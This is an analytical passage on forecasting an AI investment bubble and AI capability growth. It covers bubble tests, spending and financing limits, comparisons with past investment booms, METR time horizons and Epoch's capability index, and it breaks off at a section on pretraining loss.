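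The test can detect when growth is explosive and when it no longer is, but it does not estimate how much longer an episode will last. Even the starting date depends heavily on the version of the test. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, dated the Nasdaq's dot-com bubble from April 1995 to September 2000, six months after prices had peaked. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, used the Phillips, Shi and Yu test on monthly data and found a brief signal in May 1996, then an episode from November 1999 to March 2000. An investor who sold at the start of the main episode would have left the market five years before the peak using the first version and four months before it using the second.

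### The log-periodic model

Didier Sornette, a physicist who turned to finance, developed a model that does produce an end date. He and his colleagues argue that investors who copy each other push prices up faster and faster, with dips that come closer and closer together as the end approaches. The formula for the price p is

log p = A + x^m × [B + C × cos(ω log x − φ)].

Here x is the time left before t_c, the critical time at which the boom should end. The term with B produces the accelerating rise, and the term with C adds the dips. An analyst has to fit all seven constants, including t_c, to past prices. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, note that the theory concerns the risk of a crash and does not predict its timing with certainty. The most likely end date is t_c, but the boom may end earlier or without a crash.

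A simplified example shows how the model predicts an end date and why that date can be unreliable. Suppose the last two gaps between dips were eight months and four months, and each later gap is also half as long as the one before. The remaining gaps are two months, one month, half a month and so on, which add up to four months, so the boom should end four months after the latest dip. If the second gap was really five months, each gap is five-eighths as long as the one before, and the remaining gaps add up to more than eight months. A one-month error in dating the latest dip therefore more than doubles the predicted time left. Sornette and Vladimir Filimonov made the model easier to fit in 2013, but Wang and Chen still list unstable estimates and false alarms among its weaknesses.

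Sornette's group deserves credit for publishing forecasts before the outcome was known. In July 2009 it gave a 60% chance that the boom in Shanghai shares would end between 17 and 27 July. The index peaked on 4 August and lost more than 20% by the end of that month. This was an impressive warning, though the peak came eight days after the predicted range.

That November the group began the Financial Bubble Experiment. It wrote its forecasts in a file, published a digital fingerprint of the file, and promised to release the file six months later. This prevented anyone from altering a forecast or quietly dropping one that failed. The first round covered four assets, and the second covered seven but gave likely ending dates for only four of those.

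That makes at most eight dated forecasts in two rounds, which is too few to establish calibration. If each range had an even chance of containing the peak, a forecaster with no skill would get four out of four right one time in 16. The group also chose the assets itself, and assets often boom and fall together, so the forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests.

### Three verdicts on AI shares

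In 2026, researchers applied these methods to AI shares and reached apparently conflicting conclusions. Sarkar and Wells reported widespread exuberance, Chen and colleagues found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025, and Wang and Chen described "localized bubble dynamics".

Much of the disagreement arises because studies test different prices. Sarkar and Wells tested 12 large companies individually and found explosive growth in six between 2022 and 2026: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir and the chipmakers TSMC and Micron. Like Chen and colleagues, they found none in the Nasdaq index. An index averages over many companies, and the booms in individual shares came at different times. Sarkar and Wells dated Nvidia's boom from November 2023 to September 2024, while those of Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data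 ended.

The results also depend on the choice of test. Older tests assume that the size of random price swings stays roughly constant, so a turbulent period can look like a bubble. One of these tests flagged 11 of the 12 companies in 2022–2026 and ten of the 11 it could examine in 2018–2020. Sarkar and Wells's version, which allows volatility to change, flagged only Tesla in the earlier period. Their evidence for six bubbles is still weaker than it may appear. A share with no bubble would cross the threshold for starting an episode about 10% of the time, so about one false alarm is to be expected among 12 companies. When they calculated 95% confidence intervals for growth over the whole of 2022–2026, only Micron's lay entirely in the explosive range.

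Chen and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a sound valuation can also grow explosively. A major new technology raises profit growth for a time, and as the best years come closer, investors discount them less. Prices then curve upward even though investors are rational. The researchers simulated such markets without bubbles. A bubble test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices and in 100% when applied to the price-dividend ratio.

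They therefore tried to remove the effect of technology before testing. They estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with computer investment, productivity and patents between 2006 and 2019, and used this relationship to calculate a justified price for 2020–2025. The actual index averaged about 17% below that price, and the gap showed no explosive growth.

This test can understate a bubble, because a bubble can also raise the estimate of the justified price. If investors overpay for AI companies and the companies spend the money on data centers, the extra computer investment makes the high share prices look reasonable. Suppose a bubble has raised prices by 30%, and the spending it caused has raised the estimate of the justified price by 20%. The test would detect only about a third of the bubble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their finding limits how much unexplained growth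 there was but doesn't prove that there was no speculation. Their adjusted test detects the dot-com bubble only at the 10% significance level, and not at all with some other choices of the years used to estimate the relationship.

The two teams also disagree about individual companies. After adjusting for each company's revenue and research spending, Chen and colleagues no longer found explosive growth in Nvidia or Alphabet, but did find it in Tesla and Apple. Sarkar and Wells found the reverse for 2022–2026. A company whose sales rise as fast as its share price looks like a bubble in a test that uses only prices, but looks normal in one that accounts for sales.

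Wang and Chen's paper is a review with no new estimates. They judge, plausibly, that the bubble-like areas are privately held AI developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-center projects, while the large chip and cloud companies have real revenue. Many of the weaker businesses have no daily share price, so neither of the other two papers could have tested them.

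Even a correct diagnosis of a bubble would not show when prices will crash. Nvidia's bubble was over in September 2024 according to Sarkar and Wells's test, but the shares reached $147 that November, about eight times their price in January 2023. The "collapse" the test detected was an end to explosive growth, and shareholders who kept their shares did not lose their money.

### Dated forecasts from autumn 2026

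Several market analysts have nevertheless given dates. In September 2026 the advisory firm Capital Economics said its "best guess" was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027, having previously expected this to happen in 2026, according to Arabian Business. In March 2026 its chief markets economist, John Higgins, told Fortune (2026) that, judging by valuations, the bubble had arguably already burst. By June the firm was calling the bubble "close to bursting", Fortune (2026) reported, but expected one last surge to take the S&P 500 to 8,250 by the end of the year, before a fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027. On 4 December the index was at 7,297 and would have needed to rise 13% in under four weeks to reach 8,250. In November the firm forecast that the index would end 2027 about 17% below its October peak, according to *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*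 (Ma, 2026).

Joachim Klement of the investment bank Panmure Liberum changed his mind faster. In mid-September he expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,300 by the end of 2027. By early October his forecast was 5,000, with the AI bubble bursting in 2027 or 2028, according to 中财网's *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？* (2026). He admitted that he might be too early, and instead of telling clients to sell at once, he advised them to move into defensive shares, such as food and medicine, if the index fell below its 200-day average. Clients can follow this rule without knowing when the crash will come, although it will sometimes make them sell during a brief dip.

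Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard made a more precise forecast in a note of 22 October, which 董 summarises in *AI崩盘终极推演*. He expects the boom in AI spending to end in early 2028, with technology shares falling 40%.

The run-up study gives a rough idea of how much each forecaster claims to know. The table treats each forecast as a claim that a 40% crash in AI shares will begin in the stated period. It counts time from the end of October 2026 and assumes a constant hazard, meaning that if a crash hasn't yet begun, the chance of one beginning in the next month is always the same.

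| Forecast | Period | Probability at the hazard after a 100% run-up | Probability at the hazard after a 50% run-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klement | 2027 or 2028 | 50% | 20% |
| Capital Economics | 2027 | 30% | 10% |
| Perkins | First three months of 2028 | 6% | 2% |

It is unclear which column applies to AI. The Nasdaq Composite nearly doubled between October 2022 and early 2025, which is too slow for the 100% group, but some chip shares rose several times over. Whichever column applies, Klement's forecast is close to what a well-informed person could predict from the base rate alone. Perkins's forecast requires evidence that points to a specific quarter, and the warning signs in share prices have never been that precise. Perkins bases the date mainly on how AI companies pay for their data centers.

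## How long spending on AI computing can keep growing

We can forecast how long companies can keep paying for data centers by projecting their current spending forward and looking for what would stop it.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the figures that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors in October. The companies expect a combined $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. They spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald expects them to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027.

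Even the companies find this spending hard to predict. In January, their plans for 2026, including an estimate for Microsoft, totaled a little over $640 billion, which was about $90 billion too low with less than a year left to forecast.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) counts what all companies invest in U.S. data centers and the equipment inside them. The total is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP.

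### A ceiling on growth

Spending can't grow much faster than the economy forever. Suppose the four companies could never spend more than the equivalent of a tenth of US GDP in a year. If spending is now S and grows at rate g, while GDP grows at rate y, it reaches the ceiling after

n = ln(C / S) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + y)) years,

where C is the ceiling at today's GDP. Furman's figures imply a GDP of about $34 trillion, so C is $3.4 trillion. S is $730 billion, the middle of the companies' range. For y we can use 5%, the growth rate before inflation that Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, assumes.

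If spending grows 60% a year, it reaches the ceiling after 3.6 years, and 2030 is the first year in which annual spending exceeds it. If spending grows 20% a year, it reaches the ceiling after 11.4 years and first exceeds it in 2038. If the ceiling stayed at $3.4 trillion instead of growing, the dates would be 2030 and 2035.

A tenth of GDP is an arbitrary ceiling, so the table also shows a lower and a higher one. Each entry is the first year in which spending would exceed the ceiling.

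| Yearly growth in spending | Ceiling of 5% of GDP | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 60% | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 40% | 2029 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 20% | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |

When spending grows quickly, its exact ceiling has little effect on how long the growth can last. At 84% a year, spending would reach a fifth of GDP only about two years after reaching a twentieth. We can therefore be confident that the growth rate of autumn 2026 won't last into the 2030s.

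The calculation gives only the latest date by which growth must slow, not when a downturn will come. For example, the 60% row is consistent with spending growing 60% a year until 2029 and then rising in step with the economy for decades, but also with spending halving in 2027 while still far below any of these ceilings.

Whether spending levels off or collapses also matters for the US economy. Furman simulated both with the Federal Reserve's main model of that economy. By the third quarter of 2026, the AI buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports roughly three-quarters of the extra investment. Rising share prices brought the total to 0.6%. If the buildout levels off at the rate expected by the end of 2026, its contribution, excluding share prices, rises to about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If it ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth is about half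 a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession.

That last result is less certain than the others because, in the Fed's model, a bust has roughly the effects of a boom in reverse. Real busts can also bankrupt borrowers and make banks reluctant to lend, and booms have no equivalent effects.

### Revenue, cash and borrowing

AI companies eventually have to earn back what they spend. Google says that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies split their spending this way and the buildings last 20 years on average, their 2026 purchases will add about $92 billion a year in depreciation. A trillion dollars of purchases in 2027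 would add another $126 billion a year. The companies would also have to cover electricity and staff before making any profit.

For comparison, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November. The comparison is a little unfair because the new computers also run advertising systems and ordinary cloud services. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most US companies still used AI lightly or not at all, so demand has plenty of room to grow, though nobody knows how much it will.

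Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, warn that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Their model can explain the investment planned through 2027 only with a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The model estimates how much success the spending requires, but not how long investors would wait for it. A shortfall is also hard to see in a company's accounts at first, because the company spreads the cost of a server over six years.

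The companies' spare cash runs out sooner. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was $62 billion for the four companies combined in the year to September 2026, down from $151 billion in the year to June and $209 billion a year earlier. Another fall as large as the latest one would take it below zero. Van Nieuwerburgh, who adds Oracle to the group, projected that the five companies' capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

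A forecaster who expected the boom to end when the companies ran out of their own cash would therefore have picked roughly the end of 2026. But the companies had already begun to borrow by January 2026, when *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) described their move from cash flow to debt.

Meta is keeping the debt for its Hyperion project in Louisiana off its balance sheet. It sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion toward a total cost of about $30 billion. Meta will rent the site from 2029 in a series of four-year leases. If it leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to make up the difference, which gives lenders much of the security of a 20-year lease. The venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly.

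Large companies could borrow a lot more. At the end of 2025, Meta's debt ratio was 25% using the accounting value of its shares and only 4% using their market value. But the market-value ratio depends on the share price, and lenders can change their minds within weeks. A forecaster before the panic of 1873 would have had to predict this kind of change among buyers of railroad bonds. Weaker borrowers would probably reach their borrowing limit first. Oracle's free cash flow is already negative. The company expects it to turn positive by 2028 and plans to get suppliers and customers to cover more of the early costs.

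Long-term contracts make the date even harder to predict. In late October 2026 Bloomberg counted $3.2 trillion of future commitments by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Leases account for $1.3 trillion and other purchases for $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its share a year earlier.

The total equals about four years of the five companies' capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, although some contracts run for decades and some have nothing to do with data centers. If AI revenue falls short of expectations in 2027, construction could continue for a while because the companies have already signed contracts for it, and they would be paying for even more capacity they didn't need.

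### Electricity, chips and memory

Physical shortages are already slowing the buildout. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Carollo and colleagues found that memory-chip prices had risen. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) also reports shortages of advanced chip packaging, networking equipment, power and prepared sites.

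Epoch AI tried to forecast these limits in its August 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which covered electricity, chip production, training data, and delays in moving data around very large groups of chips. It concluded that developers could probably keep increasing the computing used in their largest training runs about fourfold a year. By 2030 a run could use about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Epoch AI expected electricity and chip supply to be the tightest limits.

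Epoch AI's forecast has held up reasonably well so far. Spending by the four large companies has nearly tripled since 2024, and the main shortages are in power and chip components, as Epoch AI expected. But Epoch AI was estimating what would be technically possible by 2030, so a financial crash in 2028 wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

Forecasts of electricity use disagree much more. According to Wang and Chen, the International Energy Agency projects that data centers worldwide will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, which is growth of only 14% a year. In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, companies complete 183 gigawatts of new data centers in the United States alone by 2032. Running nonstop, these would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, far more than the agency projects for the whole world in 2030.

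In Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, companies finish another 117 gigawatts after 2032 and never complete 227 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). About 43% of the total therefore never opens. A small change in that share would move the forecast by tens of gigawatts.

Experts surveyed in late 2025 expected a slower buildout. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for hyperscale data centers, which draw at least 100 megawatts each. Their worldwide capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024. For the end of 2030, the median expert predicted 92 gigawatts, superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) 86, and the public 83. The International Energy Agency's range was 62 to 108.

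The expert median implies 56 new gigawatts over six years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, so the increase would cost about $2.3 trillion. The largest companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and will spend about $800 billion in 2026. If they spend another $1 trillion in 2027, their three-year total will be about $2.2 trillion, nearly enough to pay for the whole increase three years before the six-year period ends.

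Some of that money goes to warehouses, replacement chips and smaller sites, and a data center opens well after its owner starts paying for it. Even so, 92 gigawatts looks low unless spending falls sharply or power shortages leave many projects unfinished. The experts answered before the companies published their plans for 2026, so they may not have expected so much spending.

Shortages could also make the boom last longer. Dave Vellante argues in SiliconANGLE's analysis that companies take longer to find out whether they have overbuilt when supply is short. While computing power is scarce, its owners can charge high prices and every new data center looks like a good investment. Prices fall only once supply catches up, as happened with long-distance fiber.

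This is plausible, so a forecaster who learns of a new power shortage should expect slower growth but not necessarily an earlier crash. A long delay in getting power could still bankrupt a company that has borrowed heavily for a site, even if customers are waiting, because it owes interest whether or not the site has electricity.

### Railroads, telecoms and shares of GDP

Forecasters could look for a level of investment at which building booms usually end. Van Nieuwerburgh compared AI with earlier American booms, but his figures changed considerably between the March and September 2026 drafts of his paper. The table shows average yearly investment as a share of US GDP.

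| Boom | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Telecoms and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.10% |
| AI, projected for 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63% |

No single threshold for investment as a share of GDP fits these cases. The telecom boom collapsed at about half the railroads' share. Spending on electrification averaged 1.1% of GDP from 1905 to 1925, about the same as telecoms in the later draft. AI investment, at 2.5% of GDP, has passed the averages for both telecoms and railroads without collapsing, so a rule based on either average would have wrongly predicted a collapse.

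An average also doesn't show when spending rose or fell during a boom. The panic of 1873 came three years into the September draft's 20-year railroad period, yet investment averaged 2.24% over the whole period. Anyone who took the panic as the end of railroad building would have missed most of it.

The comparison is also rough. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings, which published the paper, that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases and that the railroad share excludes locomotives and rolling stock. The AI share includes chips, which are arguably the equivalent of locomotives. IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. Without it, the projected AI share would be about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railroad figure.

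Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than railroad track. A railroad could stop building and run trains on its existing lines for decades, but a cloud company that stops buying servers will be running old ones within a few years. Some AI spending should therefore continue after a bust just to replace old equipment.

The size of a boom is a poor guide to when it will end, but history does justify worrying about how a bust would unfold. The historian Ahamed (2026), whose book covers the 1870s railroad boom, puts that boom at 2–3% of GDP and says its resemblance to AI leaves him "genuinely frightened". Telecom companies owed about $1 trillion when their boom ended, and 23 of them went bankrupt.

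### What slower spending would do to capability growth

AI developers use computing power both to train models and to run experiments that lead to better training methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay capability growth, as measured by METR's task time horizon.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing, and further improvements may get harder to find. After a short adjustment period, the growth of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth of experimental computing. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, then

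growth rate of time horizon = k × growth rate of total computing,

where k is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. METR's horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so it would instead double every 14 months.

A slowdown delays longer tasks more, because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen at the slower pace. Suppose the slowdown begins in 14 months, after two more doublings. A task length four doublings away would take 42 months to reach instead of 28, a delay of just over a year. One eight doublings away would take 98 months instead of 56, a delay of three and a half years.

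Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, so computing could grow somewhat even on a flat budget. Under these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, it reaches the one-month horizon seven years later than it would on the old trend.

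The evidence for a constant k is limited. The researchers compared large and small models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family used different amounts of computing but nearly the same algorithms. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, but the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

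The model's strongest assumption is that computing, not the supply of researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. If computing growth halves while hiring continues at its past pace, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result much more. If they could find better algorithms without more computing for experiments, which the model explicitly rules out, capability growth could continue, or even speed up, after spending slowed.

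METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. In early 2026 METR estimated the best model's time horizon at about 12 hours, so the assumption of a constant k could fail before any slowdown in spending begins. METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is hard to explain with a constant k unless growth in Anthropic's computing had sped up by about as much.

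## Extrapolating capability trends

Forecasters can also ignore the causes of progress and extend the trend in past measurements. Engineers have done this since the 1960s with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers have tested the method on dozens of other technologies, so we know roughly how large its errors tend to be.

### How wrong trend lines have been

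Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they picked a past year and used only data from the years just before it to forecast the cost in every later year on record. They repeated this from each following year, producing 6,391 forecasts that reached up to 20 years ahead.

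Their model is a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + noise.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and K, the standard deviation of the noise, measures how much the change varies from year to year. Because the model uses logarithms, a constant μ means the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Surprises are permanent in this model, so after an unusually large fall, the next forecast starts from the new, lower cost. Forecasters who instead draw a straight line through the points expect the cost to return to the line, and on average they do worse.

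To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest log cost and added τ times the average change over the previous m years. For a forecaster who knows K and faces independent noise each year, the average squared error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future surprises, each of which adds K² to the squared error. The second comes from misjudging the slope. Estimating the slope by averaging m noisy changes gives a squared error of K²/m. Extrapolating for τ years multiplies the slope error by τ, and so multiplies its square by τ².

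With m = 5, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 1.1 times K after one year, 3.2 times K after five and 5.5 times K after ten. The two terms are equal when τ = m, and at longer horizons uncertainty about the slope contributes more to the error than the yearly noise does.

For example, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, with a K of 0.24. A forecaster with five typical years of data would predict a 150-fold fall over the next ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 3.7 in either direction. The forecaster could be confident that transistors would get much cheaper, but the fall might be 40-fold or 550-fold.

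Real errors are larger than this, for two reasons. First, forecasters have to estimate K from the same few years of data, which doubles the expected squared error when m is 5. Second, good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this autocorrelation by adding 0.63 times the previous year's shock to each year's noise, which roughly doubled the squared error again. Together, the two corrections roughly double the typical error, to around 11K after ten years.

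The researchers chose the figure of 0.63 to match the errors they had found, even though direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged about 0.25. Still, with that one value, their simple model's predicted errors fit the actual errors at horizons from one to 20 years. They found no significant bias for the first 11 years. Progress was slightly slower than predicted at longer horizons, though few technologies have records long enough to test this.

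Even with a lot of data, a realistic forecast range is wide. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar panels, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their figures imply a median of 15 cents in 2030, an 80% range from 4 to 56 cents, and a 5% chance that the price would not fall.

Forecasters can't assume that this record applies to AI. Farmer and Lafond used the full history of each technology to decide which ones were improving, so they left out cases such as nuclear power, where a forecaster who expected falling costs would have been badly wrong. Of the 53 technologies they kept, 39 were chemicals or metals. AI progress is also harder to measure consistently, because researchers have to keep replacing their tests, whereas a dollar per watt means much the same thing in every decade.

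### Experience curves

Forecasters could try to improve their predictions by including a cause of the trend. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled, a relationship called an experience curve. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues adapted Farmer and Lafond's method to test experience curves on 51 products and technologies.

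Experience curves and plain time trends usually give similar forecasts. If total production grows by a steady percentage each year, as it does for most products, an experience curve predicts that costs will also fall by a steady percentage, so knowing production adds little. The test favored experience curves because it used the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

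The main advantage of experience curves is that forecasters can use them to answer "what if" questions. If production slows, an experience curve predicts slower progress, while a time trend predicts no change in the rate. Similarly, the model linking AI's time horizon to growth in computing predicts slower progress if that growth slows. A plain trend line is therefore reasonable while AI spending keeps growing at its usual pace, and most likely to fail when a boom ends. But an experience curve is only reliable for "what if" questions if production causes costs to fall. The causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

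### Two measures of AI capability

METR's task time horizon is the closest thing AI has to a cost curve. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the original 170 tasks came from three collections. Sixty-six of the tasks were single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, and seven were research problems that take at least eight hours. Nearly all the tasks that take between one minute and five hours came from a single collection of 97 software tasks.

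A model's time horizon is an average over tasks that vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The last widely cited measurement below that limit is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

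ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the guessed human times treated as uncertain. A plausible systematic error could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If time horizons double every four months, an error that large shifts a predicted date by only about five months.

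Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI explained this kind of model in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where it built a similar index from mathematics questions:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))).

The parameter a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the models and questions together gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. Harder benchmarks can then replace ones that every model passes, as long as some models have taken both.

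Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so a gap of two points means little. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. But index points have no everyday meaning, so a forecast that the index will reach 200 doesn't tell anyone what the models will be able to do.

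### The faster trend since 2024

The time horizon's estimated growth rate depends on which models a forecaster includes. METR calculated the doubling time from three starting years, with both sets of tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

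METR later corrected a modelling mistake, and its revised estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Growth has clearly been faster in recent years, but some of the speedup could come from the tasks used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which would have made progress look faster in those years.

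It can't explain the growth beyond the easy stretch. Time horizons doubled every three to four months, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the acceleration more formally. It fitted eight curves to the early data for each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the following months, mainly over six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

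The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a computer rewards correct answers, so progress may have sped up mainly on tasks a computer can check. METR's November 2026 update supports this explanation. According to Newsroom America, METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

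Several other upward-bending curves did almost as well as the two straight lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Six months is also a short test for curves that people use to predict the 2030s, because two curves can agree closely for that long and still differ widely after five years.

The acceleration might also be a one-off. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers were raising their spending on reinforcement learning until it matched what they spent on the earlier stage of training. They can do that only once. If growth then returned to its old rate, the acceleration would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

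### Choosing the wrong trend

The next table starts from a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 and extends three trends. It assumes 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years.

| Doubling time | Growth over three years | Time horizon in February 2029 | Date of a one-month time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 35-fold | 11 working weeks | spring 2028 |
| Four months | 512-fold | 3 working years | spring 2027 |
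| Three months | 4,096-fold | 25 working years | early 2027 |

The forecasts in the top and bottom rows differ more than a hundredfold in how long a task AI will manage in 2029, but by little more than a year in when it will manage a one-month task. This problem therefore affects forecasts of dates less than forecasts of levels, at least for near-term milestones. The range of dates is wider for a one-year task, from late 2027 to mid-2030.

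Averaging the old and recent trends does not solve the problem. Cotra compromised between them with a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she went higher because the recent trend might be faster, but her forecast soon looked too low.

Even a forecaster who knew that the trend, with its estimated 129-day doubling time, would continue couldn't predict growth precisely. The estimate's confidence interval, which covers only uncertainty about the slope, runs from 104 to 158 days. Over three years, that means growth of about 1,500-fold at 104 days or 120-fold at 158 days.

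Farmer and Lafond's results provide a rough estimate of how much yearly noise to add. They found that technologies that improve faster are more erratic, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a seven-month doubling time, K would be about 0.9. With six past yearly changes, the typical error after three years would be a factor of seven, so a forecast of 35-fold growth would be compatible with anything from fivefold to 250-fold. No technology in their data improved this quickly, and AI may be less erratic than the formula suggests. Even if K were half as large, the typical error would be a factor of about 2.7.

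### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that shows a different acceleration. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that tracking this measure is key to understanding AI progress.

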